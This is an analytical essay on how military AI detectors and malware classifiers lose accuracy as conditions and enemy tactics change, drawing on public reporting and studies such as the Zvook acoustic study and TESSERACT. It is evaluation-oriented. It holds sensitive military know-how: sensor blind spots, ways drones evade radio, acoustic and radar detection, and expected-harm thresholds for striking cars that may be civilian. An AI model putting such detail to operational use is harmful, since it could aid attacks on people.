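Reweighting the results cannot account for a class that the evaluators never tested. Suppose the targets are now 20% tanks, 50% motorcycles and 30% buggies, and the test set had no buggies. With the recalls above, the headline figure is 0.43 + 0.3u, where u is the unknown recall on buggies, so it could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.73. Testing on more tanks and motorcycles will not narrow that range. Buggies may look enough like cars for the detector to find them. But Russian soldiers have also ridden electric scooters and horses into battle, and a developer would have had little reason to put either in a military test set in 2022.

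Recall for a familiar class can also change because the enemy uses it differently. A Ukrainian soldier cited by Evans, Harvey and colleagues said that motorcyclists were now attacking mainly through open fields instead of along roads. A detector that learned motorcycles against asphalt may do worse against grass. Electric motorcycles have smaller heat signatures than petrol ones, according to a guest commentary published by RUSI, so recall measured on thermal footage of petrol motorcycles would be too high for electric ones. Soldiers on foot are the most extreme case, because thermal sheeting hides the heat that a thermal camera uses to find a person. Yevhen Zhukov of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that the tree lines had grown so dense in summer that a drone looking down could not make anything out, according to Censor.NET's *Russians step up infiltration through "greenery" and massively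 use KABs*. In all these cases the evaluator needs new pictures, as with a new kind of armour.

Weather becomes part of enemy adaptation when the enemy chooses when to attack. Suppose a detector finds 90% of tanks in clear weather and 30% in fog, and fog covers the front on one day in ten. An evaluator who averages over the calendar gets 0.84 for tanks. If Russia sends 80% of its tanks forward in fog, the recall that matters is

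0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

Evaluators therefore need recall for each class in each kind of weather, and an estimate of how often each combination occurs. A class mix averaged over the whole year would hide the problem, as would one averaged over the whole front if units near Siversk were attacking in armour in the same week that others were attacking on foot.

Splitting an assault into small groups also makes a detector with the same recall less likely to find every soldier. If 25 soldiers ride in one infantry fighting vehicle, a detector with a recall of 0.9 has a 90% chance of finding them all. Suppose the same soldiers instead move in ten groups on foot and, generously, that the detector finds each group just as reliably. If the chances are independent, it finds all ten groups only 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. At a recall of 0.5 per group, the chance is about one in a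 thousand. The infiltrators need only some of their number to arrive, so a defender needs to know how many soldiers get through unseen, which neither the headline recall nor the recall per class measures directly.

### Civilian cars and the cost of a false alarm

Motorcycles and cars are harder to identify as military targets than tanks because civilians drive them too. Frontelligence noted that Ukrainian forces have also announced motorcycle units, so a motorcycle near the front may belong to either army. In January 2026 Andrii Kovalenko, a Ukrainian official responsible for countering disinformation, said that Russian assault groups trying to enter cities sometimes dressed as civilians, according to UNITED24 Media (2026). His claim included no numbers, but if even a few groups do this, a drone cannot reliably identify soldiers by their clothing or type of vehicle.

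When military and civilian cars look the same, a drone operator has to estimate from other information the probability p that a particular car is military. Let B be the harm from letting a military car pass and C the harm from striking a civilian one. Striking does less expected harm than waiting only if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (B + C)

When the detector was looking for tanks, a false alarm usually meant a drone wasted on a wreck or a shed. If that is a tenth as bad as letting a real target pass, a strike is worthwhile when the chance that the target is real exceeds 9%. If a commander considers killing a civilian driver a hundred times worse than letting a military car pass, the threshold rises to 99%. Suppose 95% of cars in the zone closest to the front carry soldiers. A strike on any car there would meet the 9% threshold but not the 99% one. On a road far behind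 the front, where perhaps one car in five is military, a strike would fall far short of the 99% threshold.

The usual scores do not reflect this change, because F1 weights every miss and every false alarm equally. A detector that mistakes ten sheds for tanks can therefore have the same F1 as one that mistakes ten family cars for assault vehicles. To show the difference, evaluators would have to include civilian cars, vans and motorcycles in the test set as separate classes and report how often the detector flags them as targets. They would also need to measure this in each area where the unit will fly, because the number of civilians put at risk depends on the local traffic.

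## Drone detectors that listen for radio signals and engine noise

Cameras give soldiers on both sides poor warning of the drones hunting them, so many units rely instead on receivers that pick up a drone's radio signals or microphones that pick up its engine. A drone can stop transmitting or switch off its engine, which leaves that detector with no input to classify, whereas a tank under a steel shell still reflects light into a camera.

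### How a radio detector recognises a drone

A radio-controlled FPV drone uses two radio links, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying the camera's picture back. Detectors usually find the drone by its video link, because the drone transmits it continuously and from the air, where little blocks the signal. A detector sweeps a range of frequencies, measures the power in each narrow slice, and looks for slices that stand out from the background. It then compares the signal's width, timing and pattern with those of known drone transmitters.

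That comparison works only for transmitters that somebody has already recorded. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, the Ukrainian study of microphones, lists this limitation as a drawback of radio detection, along with interference from the many other transmitters near a front line.

If a drone's maker changes its signal but stays within the range the detector sweeps, the detector still measures the signal's power but may not identify it. Recording the new signal and updating the software fixes that. If the maker moves the signal to a band outside that range, the detector misses every such drone until it gets a new receiver or antenna.

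Frequency hopping is a milder problem. The transmitter jumps between channels many times a second, in an order that only the drone and its controller know. If a detector can listen to a tenth of the channels at once, it has a 10% chance of catching each hop, and its chance of catching at least one of n hops is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 65% after 10 hops and 99% after 44, which takes less than a second at 50 hops a second. But Bluetooth devices hop too, so the detector needs to catch several hops before it can raise an alarm with confidence. Hopping therefore delays detection and reduces accuracy somewhat, but a receiver that covers all the channels at once avoids most of both effects.

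### New bands and new links, 2024 to 2026

Neither army publishes its frequencies, so few of these changes have known dates. The best-dated example is Russia's use of radio detectors on its reconnaissance drones to escape Ukrainian interceptors, which are FPV drones. According to an update ISW published in autumn 2025, Ukrainian forces first saw these detectors in autumn 2024, and ZALA reconnaissance drones began to carry them that October. By early September 2025, most Supercam drones had a receiver that triggers an evasive manoeuvre when it picks up an interceptor's signal. The drone also jams the interceptor's video.

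On 25 September 2025 a Russian manufacturer, Machine Vision Systems, announced that it was producing interceptor detectors for a new frequency, 7.2 GHz. Presumably Ukrainian interceptors had started transmitting there. If so, Ukraine changed frequency and Russia responded within about 11 months of the ZALA detectors. In March 2025 Russian developers had also begun adding cameras that look for interceptors, which work whatever frequency the interceptor uses. There are no public figures on how often either device saved a drone.

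The control links of long-range drones changed faster. Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026) reports that early in 2026 Russia widely used Starlink satellite terminals to control these drones, until Ukraine got the terminals disabled. By May Russia was rapidly expanding a replacement in which the drones pass the signal to one another by radio modem, with ground relay stations along the Ukrainian and Belarusian borders. Maksym Skoretskyi, a Ukrainian electronic warfare officer, said that the signal reached up to 150 km beyond the first relay and that about 30% of Russian drones could now be steered remotely.

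This adaptation gave radio detectors more signals to pick up, because a drone that relays signals has to transmit, while one that follows a stored route need not. Skoretskyi said that Ukrainian systems were still jamming these links effectively, although a drone that loses its link can continue to its target using backup navigation.

### Fibre-optic drones

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries commands and video as light, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. Some missiles have used wires in the same way for decades. ISW's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) dates the drones' first serious effect on Ukrainian forces to mid-2024. Their reach grew from about 7 km in early spring 2025 to about 20 km that summer.

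On 13 and 14 September 2025, Russian sources published the first footage of cables on the Molniya-2, a cheap fixed-wing drone. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash, had warned that the cable would reduce the drone's range and warhead size. One Russian blogger put the range at 20 km, while another claimed that developers had fitted a 40 km cable.

Production figures are rare. The People's Front, a Kremlin political movement, claimed in early September 2025 that Russia had delivered 1,000 fibre-optic Veterok drones to the front. Around the same time, a Russian blogger complained of a shortage of fibre-optic drones for attacking Ukraine's heavy bomber drones. A Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv also reported that the Russians there still mostly flew radio-controlled drones because they lacked trained operators. Radio detectors therefore remained useful that autumn, but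 more so in some sectors than in others.

If a share f of attacking drones use a fibre-optic cable instead of radio, a radio detector that finds 90% of radio-controlled drones finds 0.9 × (1 − f) of all attacking drones, or 63% when f is 30%. Retraining cannot help it find the cable-guided drones, because the radio spectrum under one is the same as under an empty sky and, as with troops in civilian vans, no classifier can tell identical inputs apart.

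Even a new test set would still give 0.9 if it were built from recorded drone signals, because it would leave out drones that send no signal. To measure the loss, evaluators would have to list the drones that arrived, using wreckage and strike reports, and check which ones the detector had reported.

Russian tactics make the gap worse than the average suggests. ISW reported that Russian forces use fibre-optic drones to knock out Ukrainian electronic warfare equipment before sending in radio-controlled ones. The cable also let the fibre-optic drones fly in places that used to be fairly safe. In the Serebryanske Forest, where trees block radio signals, drones surprised Ukrainian troops in March 2025 by hitting their trucks on forest roads. Other drones land on a roof or beside a road and wait for up to several weeks before attacking, giving off no radio signal or sound while they wait.

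Microphones attract interest partly because fibre-optic drones still make noise in flight. The Ukrainian company Zvook says its NW0 sensor hears FPV drones, including fibre-optic ones, at 150 to 450 metres, according to Unmanned Airspace. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Acoustic Detector for FPV Drones* reports that the company advises placing the sensors 400 to 600 metres apart, so a 20 km supply road needs about 40 of them. If Zvook's claimed ranges are correct, soldiers get at most about 15 seconds' warning of a drone flying at 100 km/h when the sensor hears it at 450 metres, and about 5 seconds at 150 metres.

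### Microphones against "loud and slow" drones

Listening was Ukraine's cheapest way to track the Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia began launching in autumn 2022 and now builds itself as the Geran. Petrov (2023), writing for Janes, described the volunteer project Sky Fortress as an answer to "loud and slow" munitions. The project uses microphones to locate each drone and sends its position to gun crews.

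The ordinary Shahed has a piston engine and a propeller. A propeller produces a tone at its blade-pass frequency, which is the number of blades times the number of turns per second, and weaker tones at multiples of that frequency. Two blades turning 100 times a second produce tones at 200, 400 and 600 Hz. These tones appear as evenly spaced lines on a spectrogram, which shows the frequencies in a sound over time, and a neural network can learn to recognise the lines much as it learns the outline of a tank.

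Ukraine's acoustic sensor network had almost 10,000 sensors by July 2024, according to Defense One's *Ukraine's cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024). *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a lessons paper from NSATU, NATO's assistance mission for Ukraine, puts the number at about 14,000. It also says that national coverage would require expanding to around 12,500, so its figures probably come from different dates. The paper cites a raid in which Ukraine stopped 80 of 84 drones as proof that the sensors work, but that result covers the whole defence, including gun crews and other sensors, and doesn't show how many drones the microphones detected.

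### Jet engines, speed and altitude

Jet-powered Shaheds came into use slowly. Ukrainska Pravda knew of only one use of the Iranian jet version against Ukraine, in January 2024. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in February 2025 that Russia was setting up production of its own version, the Geran-3, and its wreckage turned up in Ukraine that June. The Geran-4, which has a stronger engine, entered combat in May 2026, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Ukraine’s defence intelligence details Russia’s new Geran-4 jet-powered strike drone*.

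In May, Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia could build up to 500 Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones a month. By August its estimate had risen to about 3,000, according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. That month the agency also reported that Russia had stopped making the Geran-3, whose airframe was too weak for fast flight and manoeuvre, according to the Ukrainian news site Telegraf.

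The table combines Ukrainian counts from 2026. The May figure is based on an open-source group's estimate of 10 to 12 launches a day, and the June figure on the air force's statement that July's total was five times higher than June's. The July count is Beskrestnov's, from The Irish Times' *Russia’s new jet-powered drones are fuelling anxiety in Ukraine* (2026). The September figures, from UA.News' *Jet-powered drones traveling at 400 km/h*, cover only the Shaheds that Ukraine shot down.

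| Month (2026) | Jet-powered | Total | Jet share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | About 340 | Nearly 7,500 launched | About 5% |
| June | About 300 | Under 6,000 launched | At least 5% |
| July | 1,500 | Under 5,000 launched | At least 30% |
| September | 1,935 shot down | 4,657 shot down | 42% |

The September share cannot be compared with the others because the launch totals probably include decoys. It may understate the share of jets among the Shaheds launched, since Ukrainian officials acknowledge they stop fewer jets than piston drones. Still, the mix of sounds over Ukraine changed greatly between June and July. A test set recorded in spring would have contained very few jets, even though Ukraine had known about them for a year.

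People who compared the old Shahed to a moped say the new one sounds like a whistle or the quieter whoosh of an aeroplane, according to The Irish Times. It has no propeller, so the evenly spaced tones disappear. In Zvook's training data, the "drone" class consists mostly of Shahed-type and other long-range drones with electric or internal combustion engines, and a separate "jet aircraft" class covers anything with a jet turbine. A Geran-4 belongs in the drone class by purpose but in the jet class by sound, so a detector might pick it up and label it a jet aircraft. That mistake is dangerous for a gun crew, because Ukraine uses its own fighter jets to shoot these drones down.

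Speed reduces the value of an alarm even when the detector is right. If a microphone first hears a drone at distance d, and the drone flies straight towards it at speed v, the warning time is

T = d/v − d/c

where c is the speed of sound, about 340 m/s. The second term is there because the drone keeps flying while its sound travels. The maker of FENEK, another Ukrainian acoustic system, claims that it detects Shaheds at up to 3 km, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian FENEK Acoustic Systems Now Capable of Detecting Cruise Missiles*. At that distance, the piston drone's 185 km/h leaves 50 seconds and the Geran-4's 500 km/h leaves 13. The drone is 2.7 times as fast, but the warning is almost four times shorter. Recall does not register this loss at all, since the detector found the drone both times. Sensors farther out along the route can make up for it if they pass on the track fast enough.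 Jets also slow down on long flights to save fuel, according to Ukrainska Pravda, so the loss is greatest near the front.

A drone can fly too high for acoustic detectors to hear. The Ukrainian MP Serhiy Rakhmanin said in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian jet Shaheds fly too high for short-range air defenses* (2026) that the Geran-4 and Geran-5 can fly at 7 to 10 km. That is more than twice the distance at which FENEK's maker claims the system can hear an ordinary Shahed. Even if a machine-gun crew heard a drone at that height, their guns could not reach it.

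Ukrainian military intelligence describes the jet-powered Geran-4 as Russia's answer to Ukraine's interceptor drones, which had helped to push the interception rate for piston drones to a peak of around 95%. The switch to jets also made microphones less effective, but as a side effect. Colonel Artem Skurativskyi, a Ukrainian air defence officer, said in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new drone outruns old Shahed by four times* that the jet-powered Geran-3 is easier to detect on radar and vulnerable to shoulder-fired heat-seeking missiles. Ukraine's jet-powered interceptor entered service on 21 August 2026, about 14 months after the first Geran-3 wreckage was found. An engineer on another interceptor project told The Kyiv Independent that the jets' slow introduction had given developers advance warning.

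In November 2026 Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to President Zelenskyy, described a change that directly affects microphones. He said in UA.News' *Russian Shaheds Can Attack Silently* that jet drones shut off their engines before impact and cover the last stretch in silence. He denied a rumour that they carry an extra electric motor for this. UNN's *They can approach from nowhere* adds his warning that some drones also approach extremely low, where radar cannot detect them. A drone using both tactics could evade microphones and radar at once.

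ISW thought the silent approach might get past some acoustic sensors (Vivdych, 2026, *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past some of Ukraine's acoustic sensors*). It would probably evade only some of them, because if a drone glides for its last 2 km, microphones beside the target may pick up nothing, but those farther back along its route would already have picked up the engine. The network would lose the end of the track, which a gun crew near the target needs most. All these reports of silent attacks trace back to Beskrestnov, who did not say how many drones got through this way.

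### The Zvook study: a large fall without a new drone

Acoustic detectors can also perform badly for reasons unrelated to the enemy. Early on, Zvook's developers spent a month stopping their system from mistaking a cow's mooing for a missile engine, according to AlgorithmWatch's *From cloning actors’ voices to detecting missiles*. In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, presented in Bath in May 2026, Vadym Vilhurin and two colleagues used Zvook's recordings to measure how much such errors matter.

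The dataset contained more than 300,000 nine-second sound clips, labelled by ear. Some came from microphones 10 to 40 metres up on communication towers, which record Shaheds, aircraft and helicopters. The rest came from microphones about a metre above the ground, most of them near the front, where soldiers' voices, music and machinery drown out many other sounds. The aim was to recognise small drones, mainly FPV and Mavic types, including fibre-optic ones. Only the ground microphones had recorded small drones.

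| Data | Collected | Small-drone clips | Ground-level noise clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small training set | Field tests away from combat | 441 | 2,519 |
| Full training set | Field tests away from combat | 4,648 | 5,316 |
| Validation set | Winter, combat zones and field tests | 805 | 343 |
| Test set | Spring, combat zones only, new locations | 2,545 | 2,549 |

The team kept all clips from one continuous recording in the same set so that near-copies would not end up in different sets. The three sets also come from separate periods, which makes this close to a time-ordered test.

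A detector trained only on the ground-level clips missed nine drones in ten. The team therefore added the tower recordings to give the network thousands of clips of other aircraft to learn from. The team then changed the method step by step, averaging the model over several points in training, mixing background noise into the training clips, and hiding part of the loudest passage in each clip so that the network had to learn the weaker tones. It also added a layer that keeps frequency bands apart and a filter, called PCEN, that suppresses steady sounds such as wind. The scores below are percentages for small drones only.

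| Detector | F1, winter validation | F1, spring test | Recall, winter | Recall, spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, with tower recordings | 91.4 | 49.8 | 84.1 | 34.6 |
| Averaging added | 96.2 | 59.7 | 92.7 | 45.3 |
| Noise mixing added | 83.2 | 75.6 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Loudest-passage masking added | 90.6 | 75.2 | 97.8 | 72.5 |
| Frequency layer added | 96.1 | 77.8 | 96.4 | 67.1 |
| Same with PCEN, small training set | 96.1 | 77.9 | 95.3 | 67.5 |
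| Same with PCEN, full training set | 97.1 | 78.6 | 96.1 | 73.6 |
| Two models combined, full training set | 98.2 | 82.2 | 97.0 | 73.9 |
| Zvook's existing system | 96.4 | 69.1 | 93.7 | 59.9 |
| AST-Drone, open-source | 42.8 | 55.4 | 63.1 | 63.6 |

The study's main reported result is a rise in F1 from 55.4% to 78.6%. The lower score is from AST-Drone, a public model that the team did not train on Zvook's data. Zvook's existing system is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same full dataset as the new models. The new single model beats it by 9.5 points, and the combined pair beats it by 13.

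The winter scores were a poor guide to the spring scores. After averaging, the detector scored 96.2 in winter and 59.7 in spring. With the frequency layer it scored 96.1 in winter and 77.8 in spring, so two detectors that scored almost the same on the winter validation data differed by 18 points in spring. Mixing in noise lowered the winter F1 by 13 points and raised the spring F1 by about 16. A developer who looked only at the winter F1 would have rejected noise mixing, the most useful change in the study. The team may have had better grounds for keeping it, because it chose between versions of a model by their average score over all the classes, which the published results omit. But if the spring scores influenced the choice, the final score of 78.6 slightly overstates the detector's performance.

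More data of the same kind barely helped. Training on the full set, which has ten times as many small-drone clips as the small set, raised the spring F1 by only 0.7 points with PCEN and lowered it by 0.7 without. The extra clips came from field tests away from combat, so the network learned little from them about the sounds of a combat zone in spring.

To find out what had changed, Vilhurin and colleagues looked at how the network represents each clip internally, as a point in a space where similar sounds lie close together. They measured how many of each clip's ten nearest neighbours came from the same season. For background noise at ground level the share was 94 to 99%, depending on the model, so winter and spring noise hardly mixed. For the drones it was 71 to 75%. Perfect mixing would give about 63% for the drones, if the measurement covered the 3,350 small-drone clips in the two sets,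 because three quarters of those are from spring. The drone sounds therefore shifted only a little. Vilhurin and colleagues take this as a sign that the drone sounds had no seasonal shift, which is slightly too strong, since their plot shows the winter and spring drone clips in two distinct clusters.

Recordings differed as much between microphone types as between seasons. Noise recorded on towers and noise recorded on the ground formed separate groups, and 96 to 98% of a sample's neighbours came from the same type of microphone. The changes to the method did not clearly fix this. A model trained to tell the two types apart did much worse after the changes, which suggests that the sounds had become more alike, but by another measure the improved models separated the microphone types more sharply than the baseline had.

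The false alarms also point to noise as a cause of the fall. The final single model's scores imply about 16 false alarms in the winter set and about 350 in the spring set. The spring set has only seven times as many clips of ground-level noise, so the extra clips don't account for the whole increase. Distance to the drone explains little of the fall, since the labellers judged only 241 of the 2,545 spring drones to be far away.

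The spring recordings differed from the winter ones in season, location and the amount of fighting nearby, and the study cannot separate the effects of these differences. It also cannot rule out a change in the drones, because it puts all small drones in one class, so a shift from Mavics to FPVs would not show up in the labels. But the starting model's recall fell from 84.1% to 34.6% with no evidence of any new Russian countermeasure. A unit that saw this happen to its detector in the field could easily conclude that the enemy had found a way to evade it, and spend weeks looking for a new type of drone.

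Developers can also adapt a detector to new background noise much more easily than to a new drone engine. Soldiers can record the noise at a new position whenever no drone is flying, and developers can mix it into drone recordings they already have, much as the study did. To help identify why a detector's performance dropped, an evaluator could add spring noise to winter drone recordings and test the detector on them. If it missed these drones as often as real spring drones, the noise would explain the drop. If it detected most of them, there would be good reason to suspect that the drones themselves had changed.

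## Malware detectors: measuring how fast a classifier ages

Malware is software written to do harm, and a malware detector sorts apps or files into harmful and harmless ones. Ceschin et al. (2024) describe an arms race in which attackers keep making new variants and craft samples to get past the models that defenders train. Malware researchers have millions of dated samples, which no public collection of battlefield footage provides. They can train a classifier on one year's samples and measure, month by month, how its score falls afterwards.

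### Three rules for a time-ordered test

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) worked out the method that later studies of Android malware follow. Published classifiers had reached F1 scores of up to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, but the paper argued that flawed tests had inflated those scores.

They drew 129,728 apps dated January 2014 to December 2016 from AndroZoo, a public archive of more than 8.5 million Android apps. About one in ten was malware. The labels came from VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs. Apps that no program flagged counted as harmless, and apps that four or more flagged counted as malware. The team left out apps that one to three programs flagged, which make up about 13% of the archive.

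They then tested two well-known classifiers. Drebin checks an app for a long list of features and gives each one a weight. MaMaDroid models which of Android's functions call which others. The tests had to follow three rules:

- Every training app is older than every test app.
- Within each test period, the harmful and harmless apps come from the same window of time.
- The share of malware in the test set matches the share in the wild, which the team put at 10% for Android.

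The table shows the F1 scores when the first two rules were broken and when they were kept. Malware made up 10% of the apps in every row.

| How the apps were split | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random, regardless of date | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on newer apps, tested on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmful and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

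Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split puts members of nearly every family in the training data, so almost all the malware in the test is related to programs the classifier was trained on. In use, the classifier also has to detect malware from families that did not exist when it was trained.

The third row shows a subtler fault. If the malware is older than the harmless apps, a classifier can score well by learning to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by the Android functions they use. Battlefield data could easily have the same fault. If a developer filmed tanks in winter and civilian cars in summer, a detector might learn to recognise snow instead of tanks.

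Breaking the third rule can hide ageing completely. MaMaDroid's published score of 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues put 90% malware in both the training and the test data, Drebin scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, even with a time-ordered split. A program that labelled every app as malware would score 0.95 on that test, because it would catch all the malware and 90% of its alarms would be correct.

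Drones mostly film fields and roads, so real targets are far rarer than one object in ten. As with the striped trucks, a smaller share of alarms is correct when targets are rarer, so a test set full of vehicles would overstate a target detector's precision.

### AUT, the average score over time

A single score for two years of test data hides when the fall happened. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore scored the classifiers separately for each month and summarised the results in a measure called Area Under Time (AUT):

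AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})]/2

N is the number of test periods and f(x_k) is the score in period k, which can be F1, precision or recall. The formula averages the scores of each pair of neighbouring periods and then averages the results, so the first and last periods count half as much as the others. A classifier with no errors in any period would have an AUT of 1.

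Over 24 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used the same features as Drebin. Drebin and the neural network had looked about equally good with random splits. The neural network aged more slowly, but Drebin did better in the first few months. A user who can retrain often might therefore prefer Drebin, while one who cannot would be better off with the neural network.

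AUT cannot replace the monthly scores, because detectors with very different monthly scores can have the same AUT. Suppose one detector scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 over four months. Its AUT is (0.85 + 0.7 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.68. A second detector that scores 0.68 every month has the same AUT. A unit that needs a score of at least 0.8 could use the first detector for two months but could never use the second.

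The classifiers mostly failed by missing malware. Over the two years, Drebin's AUT was 0.75 for precision but 0.48 for recall, and MaMaDroid's was 0.77 for precision but 0.20 for recall. A user who checked only the alarms would have found about three in four correct and might have thought the classifier was working well.

### What retraining recovers

Pendlebury and colleagues also measured how much new labelling slows the decline. At the end of each month they labelled some or all of that month's apps, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier. When they labelled only some, they chose the apps the classifier was least certain about, a technique called active learning.

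| Apps labelled each month | Labels over 24 months | Drebin AUT | MaMaDroid AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

About 30 well-chosen labels a month gave Drebin more than half of the gain from labelling every app. Labelling every app would mean about 100 a day, and an earlier study cited in the paper estimated that an average company can label 80 a day. Even then, Drebin's AUT stayed below the 0.91 it scored on a random split. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, warns that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining.

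These gains are probably overstated. Antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, so the team ended its dataset in December 2016 to keep its labels reliable. A company that retrained in 2015 would have had to use less reliable verdicts or inspect the apps by hand.

The team also tried two methods that need no new labels. One was to raise the share of malware in the training data while keeping it at 10% in the test data. With half of its training apps malicious, MaMaDroid's AUT rose from 0.32 to 0.53, and it missed 2,689 malicious apps instead of 5,689. But its false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160. A phone owner may accept that trade-off, but it would be much harder to justify for a weapon that flies over civilian traffic.

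The other was to let the classifier set aside apps it had low confidence about, for people to check later. Drebin's AUT rose to 0.72, with 10,283 apps set aside. MaMaDroid's fell to 0.28, although it set aside 3,595 apps. This method fails when a classifier is confident but wrong, which may have happened with MaMaDroid.

### Longer tests and language models, 2025 and 2026

Later researchers kept the three rules and extended the test period. *LAMDA* (2025) presents a collection of Android apps with a near test period (2016–2017) and a far one (2018–2025). The classifiers train on two earlier years, except for the last month of each, which is used to measure their performance before any ageing. F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017. A similar test on another Android collection, API Graph, showed only modest changes from year to year. So a rate of ageing measured on one collection may be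 badly wrong for another, even when both contain the same kind of software.

*DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition that uses AUT to pick the winner. Entrants train their classifiers on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The classifiers are then tested in four rounds of 25,000 apps each, spread over 2020 to 2022, with nine harmless apps for every malicious one. The organisers attribute the decline in performance in this track to the natural evolution of software.

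Other studies tried to slow the ageing. *TIF* (2025) trains classifiers to rely on features that stay stable over time. It also warns that comparing scores year by year can mislead, because malware families appear unevenly. A classifier may score badly in a year when a difficult family was common, just as a month of motorcycle assaults can lower a target detector's score. *DRMD* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train one program to classify apps, choose which ones to label and set aside doubtful ones.

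In 2026 two groups replaced the trained classifier with AI agents, which examine an app and reason about its purpose. *Moirae* (2026) tested such a system on apps from 2017 to 2021 and compared it with older detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. One of these detectors, CL-Malware, fell from 92.5% accuracy in 2017 to 61.5% in 2021. The agents needed no training on the older apps, and their accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%.

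*MARD* (2026) also reports stable results for its agents, but it gives CL-Malware an accuracy of 71.4% in 2021, ten points higher than in *Moirae*. Both studies used CL-Malware as a baseline for their own system to beat, and the gap shows how much a measured rate of ageing depends on who sets up the test.

Accuracy is also a poor measure here. The agents in *Moirae* found only about 77% of the malware in 2021, because some malicious behaviour did not appear while the system was running the app. With that recall, an overall accuracy of 90.7% is possible only if malware made up no more than about 40% of that year's apps. A program that never raised an alarm would then have been right at least about 60% of the time, so CL-Malware's 61.5% accuracy may be no better than having no detector.

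A more serious reason to doubt that the agents resist ageing is that their language models almost certainly learned from text written after 2021, some of it probably describing the malware of 2017 to 2021. That would break the rule that training data must be older than test data, even though nobody trained the agents on the apps themselves. A proper test would need apps that appeared after the language model's training ended. Anyone who tests a general-purpose vision model on turtle tanks faces the same problem, because the tanks have been all over the internet since 2024.

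### RAND's advice to the US Air Force

*Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report requested by the US Air Force on what AI cannot do in war, covers two cybersecurity tasks, detecting network intrusions and identifying malware. The researchers found distribution shift in the standard data sets for both tasks, though the shift was easier to detect in some than in others. They also found that training data must be recent as well as good. When only recent data are useful, developers have less to train on, which limits how good the system can become.

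Steier and colleagues recommend that the owner of any AI-based cybersecurity system run segmentation tests to estimate how fast the data decay and, from that, the system's shelf life, which is how long it can be used before it needs complete retraining. The simplest such test would divide the data into periods, train the system on one period and test it on each later one. The estimated shelf life is the number of periods before the score drops below the user's minimum.

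The estimate assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is doubtful when an enemy causes the change. Excalibur's record stayed roughly valid for about a year, then jamming made it out of date within months. A decay rate measured in that first year would have been close to zero and would have predicted that the record would stay valid for a very long time.

They also recommend checking with statistical comparisons such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which needs no labels. The test compares one measurement, such as the length of each vehicle in the picture, between an old sample and a new one. For every possible length, it calculates the share of vehicles in each sample that are that length or shorter. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares.

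With 400 vehicles in the old sample and 50 in the new one, that gap has to reach about 0.20 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If a fifth of the vehicles are now motorcycles, shorter than anything in the old sample, the test would only just detect the change. It would also raise an alarm if the drones had started flying lower, and it would miss a change in what a vehicle's appearance indicates, such as when soldiers start riding in civilian vans. The test can prompt an evaluator to collect new labels, but it cannot replace them.

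### How many weeks of test data to pool

Evaluators face the same shortage of recent data as developers. Pendlebury and colleagues recommend using the shortest test periods that still contain at least about 1,000 objects each, which for Android apps meant one month. A drone unit that labeled 50 real targets a week would need 20 weeks to reach 1,000.

Suppose the detector's recall is near 0.8 and falling by two percentage points a week, and the evaluator estimates today's recall by pooling the labelled targets from the last w weeks. The estimate has two sources of error. The sampling variance, which measures the effect of chance, is

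0.8 × 0.2 / (50w) = 0.0032/w

The pooled targets are also w/2 weeks old on average, when recall was 0.02 × w/2 = 0.01w higher than it is today. Adding the square of that gap to the variance gives the mean squared error:

0.0032/w + 0.0001w²

The first term shrinks and the second grows as the evaluator adds older data. The table gives both errors in percentage points, along with the typical total error (the root mean squared error).

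| Weeks pooled | Targets | Error from chance | Error from age | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| 2.5 | 125 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 200 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 400 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 12 | 600 | 1.6 | 12.0 | 12.1 |

The best window is about 2.5 weeks. A twelve-week window contains nearly five times as many targets, but its error is almost three times as large.

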